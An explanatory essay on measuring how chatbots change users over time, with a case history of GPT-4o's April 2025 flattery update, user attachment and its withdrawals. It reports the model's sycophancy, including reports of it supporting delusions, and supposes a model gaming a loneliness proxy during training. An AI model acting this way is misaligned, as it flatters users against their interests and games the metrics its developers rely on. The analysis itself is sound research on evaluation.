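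To test whether reduced checking can stand in for later errors, an insurer could randomly assign employees to different versions of its assistant, perhaps one that shows its sources, one that expresses doubt and one that does neither. It would record how much employees check in week four and count the wrong answers that reach customers in week 26. If the versions that reduced checking most also led to the most errors, and versions with equal checking led to equal errors, the measure would have passed a fairly demanding test. If two versions led to equal checking but different numbers of errors, the insurer would know that the assistant also affects errors in ways other than by changing how much employees check.

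Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations that extend over long periods, develop measures of how users change, and use those measures in training AI models. This work would add many more candidate early measures. For example, a program might use a person's messages to a chatbot to estimate her score on a loneliness questionnaire. It could update the estimate after every conversation, and researchers could look for when a slow change starts to accelerate.

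Mitchell and colleagues caution that such programs are only weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. A user may be lonely without ever mentioning it. The program also has to account for the time between conversations, which can't be inferred from the amount of text.

Even a program that reproduced the questionnaire's scores perfectly would only measure how lonely the user is today. To replace waiting, today's score would also have to predict how she will be in a year. Researchers would need to validate the measurement and the prediction separately.

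Using the measures in training carries a further risk. If developers reward a model for lowering estimated loneliness, it may learn to steer users away from the words the program uses to make the estimate. The score would then improve without users becoming any less lonely. Google used its predictions to adjust its ads, so acting on a substitute measure can work, but a developer that does so has to keep checking the late outcome.

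### Testing the model and the people separately

Jacob Steinhardt, who works on evaluating AI behaviour at the research organisation Transluce, suggested in a forum comment (posted as jsteinhardt) studying separately how a given AI behaviour affects people and how often a particular system behaves that way. Longitudinal studies, together with existing psychology and expert judgement, would show the effects on people, while short conversations between the system and a simulated user would show how often the behaviour occurs.

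Suppose a six-month study finds that each additional flattering reply per day increases users' dependence on a chatbot by 0.02 SD. In test conversations, an old model gives three such replies a day and a new one gives eight. The new model should increase dependence by 0.10 SD more than the old one. The developer can make this prediction within days, before anyone outside the company has used the new model.

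Here the early measure describes the model instead of its users, so the developer doesn't have to wait for users to show signs of adapting. The tests also apply in the same way to every model and don't require access to millions of users, which Steinhardt thinks would help independent evaluators more than large companies.

The simulated user has to be realistic for only one conversation. This matters because Mitchell and colleagues report that simulations become unrealistic over long periods. They also report that simulations can't reveal risks absent from their training data. Steinhardt would rely on real people to study long-term effects. He gives the example of a study that paid a random group of Facebook users to stop using the site and measured how their well-being changed. Such a study can measure a possible harm without exposing anyone to more of it, but it measures recovery, which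 may take more or less time than the harm took to develop.

The two answers may not combine as simply as in the example. People who hear eight compliments a day may start to discount them, making the effect smaller than 0.10 SD. A model that remembers past conversations may flatter more convincingly, giving each compliment a larger effect. Steinhardt would therefore also use longitudinal studies to check the combined prediction. If the real increase in dependence were 0.25 SD instead of 0.10, a trial with about 700 people in each group could reliably detect the discrepancy. The trial would still take six months, and it would help only with behaviours that somebody had thought to count.

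## GPT-4o: what surfaced in days and what took months

Researchers can count flattering replies in an afternoon, but they need months to learn whether flattery makes people dependent. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). When an update made the model excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI recognised the problem within three days, but it didn't publish its first estimate of how many users might be emotionally reliant on ChatGPT until almost a year and a half after the model's release.

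### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained the update. Training rewards a model for replies that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured flattery. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

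The new version generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement.

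OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised nearly any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) mentions reports that it supported delusions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to find because it was visible in the model's output. Anyone who was praised for a hopeless business plan could post a screenshot, and readers could judge the reply without knowing the user or waiting for the user to change. OpenAI could have found the problem before release by giving the old and new versions the same fifty bad ideas and comparing the replies. The user trial missed it because it measured whether people liked the replies, and flattery can make people like them more.

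In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Complaints came within days, so OpenAI did not have to wait the few weeks it may well take users to tire of flattery.

People also noticed the change because it was sudden, and Saturday's ChatGPT was plainly different from Wednesday's. If the flattery had increased a little with each update over a year, users might have got used to it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Restoring the previous version removed the extra flattery, but not whatever flattery that version already produced.

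### Early signs of attachment

In its August 2024 safety report for GPT-4o, OpenAI had already described testers who seemed to be forming a bond with the model. One wrote, "This is our last day together." The company considered such remarks harmless in themselves but called for research into how the effects might develop over longer periods.

That autumn OpenAI began a study with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to The New York Times, it was the company's first study of its users' emotional attachment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey of 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, but people appeared sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and the heaviest users reported slightly more distress about such changes.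 This was a mild form of the reaction that followed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o nine months later.

The researchers also used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as pet names, in the voice conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users changed little over three months, but small groups came to show more cues or fewer. The study could not show how attachment begins, because people entered it only once they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on a given day. It also could not show what had caused an increase.

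In its May 2025 account of the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". It gave no figures, so it is unclear why it saw more of this use. A larger share of users may have been asking for such advice, or OpenAI may have been paying more attention. ChatGPT also grew from over 400 million weekly users in February to 500 million in April, which would produce more of these conversations even if nobody's habits changed.

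OpenAI also admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its pre-release checks. By then it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks.

### Two unplanned withdrawal tests

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5. Many users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and on 12 August OpenAI restored it to the menu for all paying users.

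This withdrawal test revealed an attachment that usage figures could not have shown. Nearly everyone who opened ChatGPT got GPT-4o by default, so someone who would happily switch to another model and someone who would grieve for GPT-4o could have identical usage records.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show that some people were strongly attached but can't be used to estimate how many.

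The withdrawal was a flawed test of attachment. Nobody had measured the same people beforehand, and no comparison group kept the model. OpenAI also said, in an announcement that Willison reproduced, that the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, links the protests to this system. Some users also objected to losing the choice of model. Among the 31 posts in Lai's sample that used words such as "forced", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the rest.

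The test could also have missed much of the attachment, because users lost one model but kept ChatGPT. Someone who relied on the chatbot every evening, and didn't care which model answered, could carry on as before. OpenAI would have had to switch off ChatGPT itself to reveal that kind of reliance.

The second withdrawal removed some of these problems. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This time users had 15 days' notice and had been able to try GPT-5 for six months, so neither surprise nor a bad first day with GPT-5 explains their reaction.

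Wu collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and activity was highest around the retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% said there was no equivalent alternative. At least some people had evidently stayed attached. But all the posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each, and an organised campaign can stay active without anyone becoming more attached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own replacements.

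The 0.1% figure understated how much the retirement mattered to these people. OpenAI restored the model in August only for paying customers, VentureBeat reported, so the count could not include free users who missed it. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. The figure also doesn't distinguish people who used GPT-4o to write slogans from people who talked to it about their marriages.

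The withdrawal was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, and software developers kept access to it. Researchers studying whether people recover from losing a model would therefore first have to find out who had stopped using GPT-4o.

### The estimate of October 2025

Between the two withdrawals, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

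OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 1,000 people in every million are reliant. If a detector finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it flags about 1,800 people, more than half of them wrongly. The estimate would be 0.18% when the true share was 0.10%.

The estimate also came too late to measure reliance on GPT-4o as the default model. Most users had been on GPT-5 since August. In September, OpenAI began moving some emotional conversations to other models, even if the user had selected GPT-4o, and according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it changed GPT-5's responses to distressed users on 3 October. The share might have been higher or lower a year earlier. There are also separate lawsuits over clinical harms, and OpenAI reports that a California court is handling a number of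 mental-health cases about ChatGPT together.

### Where the time went

| Date | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | 87 | OpenAI reports signs of attachment among testers |
| Mid-November 2024 | about 185 | Survey of users |
| 2 May 2025 | 354 | OpenAI acknowledges the growth of personal advice |
| 7 August 2025 | 451 | First withdrawal |
| 27 October 2025 | 532 | First estimate of the share of users showing signs of reliance |
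| 13 February 2026 | 641 | Retirement from ChatGPT |

A minority already called ChatGPT a friend in the November survey, so some people needed at most six months to become attached. Testers' remarks suggest that it could happen much faster. The October estimate came seventeen and a half months after release, and the time the first attachments took to form can't explain at least eleven of those months. More people may have become attached during that time, but a company with hundreds of millions of users did not need to wait for them before it started counting.

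OpenAI did not study attachment systematically for about the first five months. Its research with MIT became public only in spring 2025 and mainly covered voice mode users. The estimate for all users came about six months later. Most of the delay in the public record therefore looks like detection lag.

Part of this lag arose because only OpenAI had the data. Outsiders could not search ChatGPT's conversations for signs of reliance or see which users kept choosing GPT-4o. But they could have surveyed users, as Zhang and colleagues did with Character.AI, and asked how they would feel about losing the model. Some of the months when only OpenAI could have measured these effects were also months when nobody was measuring them, so we can't say how many months of the lag each cause accounts for.

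It is also uncertain when people became attached. ChatGPT was already eighteen months old when GPT-4o came out, so some people in the November survey may have become attached to it before that release. Their attachment would have taken longer than six months to form, but OpenAI could also have measured it sooner. The company could narrow down the timing by counting the days from when each user joined to their first affectionate message.

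Even exact dates would not show whether the attachment was harmful. A lonely person may be better off with GPT-4o than with nobody, or may stop looking for friends because of it. We can't tell these cases apart from the posts about the withdrawals, and randomised trials of warmer and more flattering models have so far lasted only a few weeks. The extra flattery in April lasted only a few days, so we also don't know whether it made anyone more attached.

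### Whether OpenAI's approach worked

This history arguably shows iterative deployment working, since OpenAI found and corrected problems it had not tested for. After the April update, it began adding tests for flattery to its release process. In October it promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety checks for future models. It also gave users notice before the second withdrawal. When clinicians compared replies to 507 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, the new GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o.

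But these tests measure a model's replies, and better replies do not guarantee that fewer people become reliant. The first correction was also incomplete. Although OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was meaningfully better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, the August version met the company's standard only 50% of the time in its own test, compared with 97% for the October version. OpenAI chose hard conversations for this test, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer bad replies.

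A more serious objection is that the correction came after hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o. Most of them were probably unharmed, and OpenAI had to let some people use the model for a long time to observe long-term attachment, but it did not need 500 million. Suppose its detector would flag 0.10% of users after six months with an older model and 0.15% with a new one. A randomised trial with about 78,000 people in each group could reliably detect that difference. The trial would have made everyone else wait six months for the new model's improvements.
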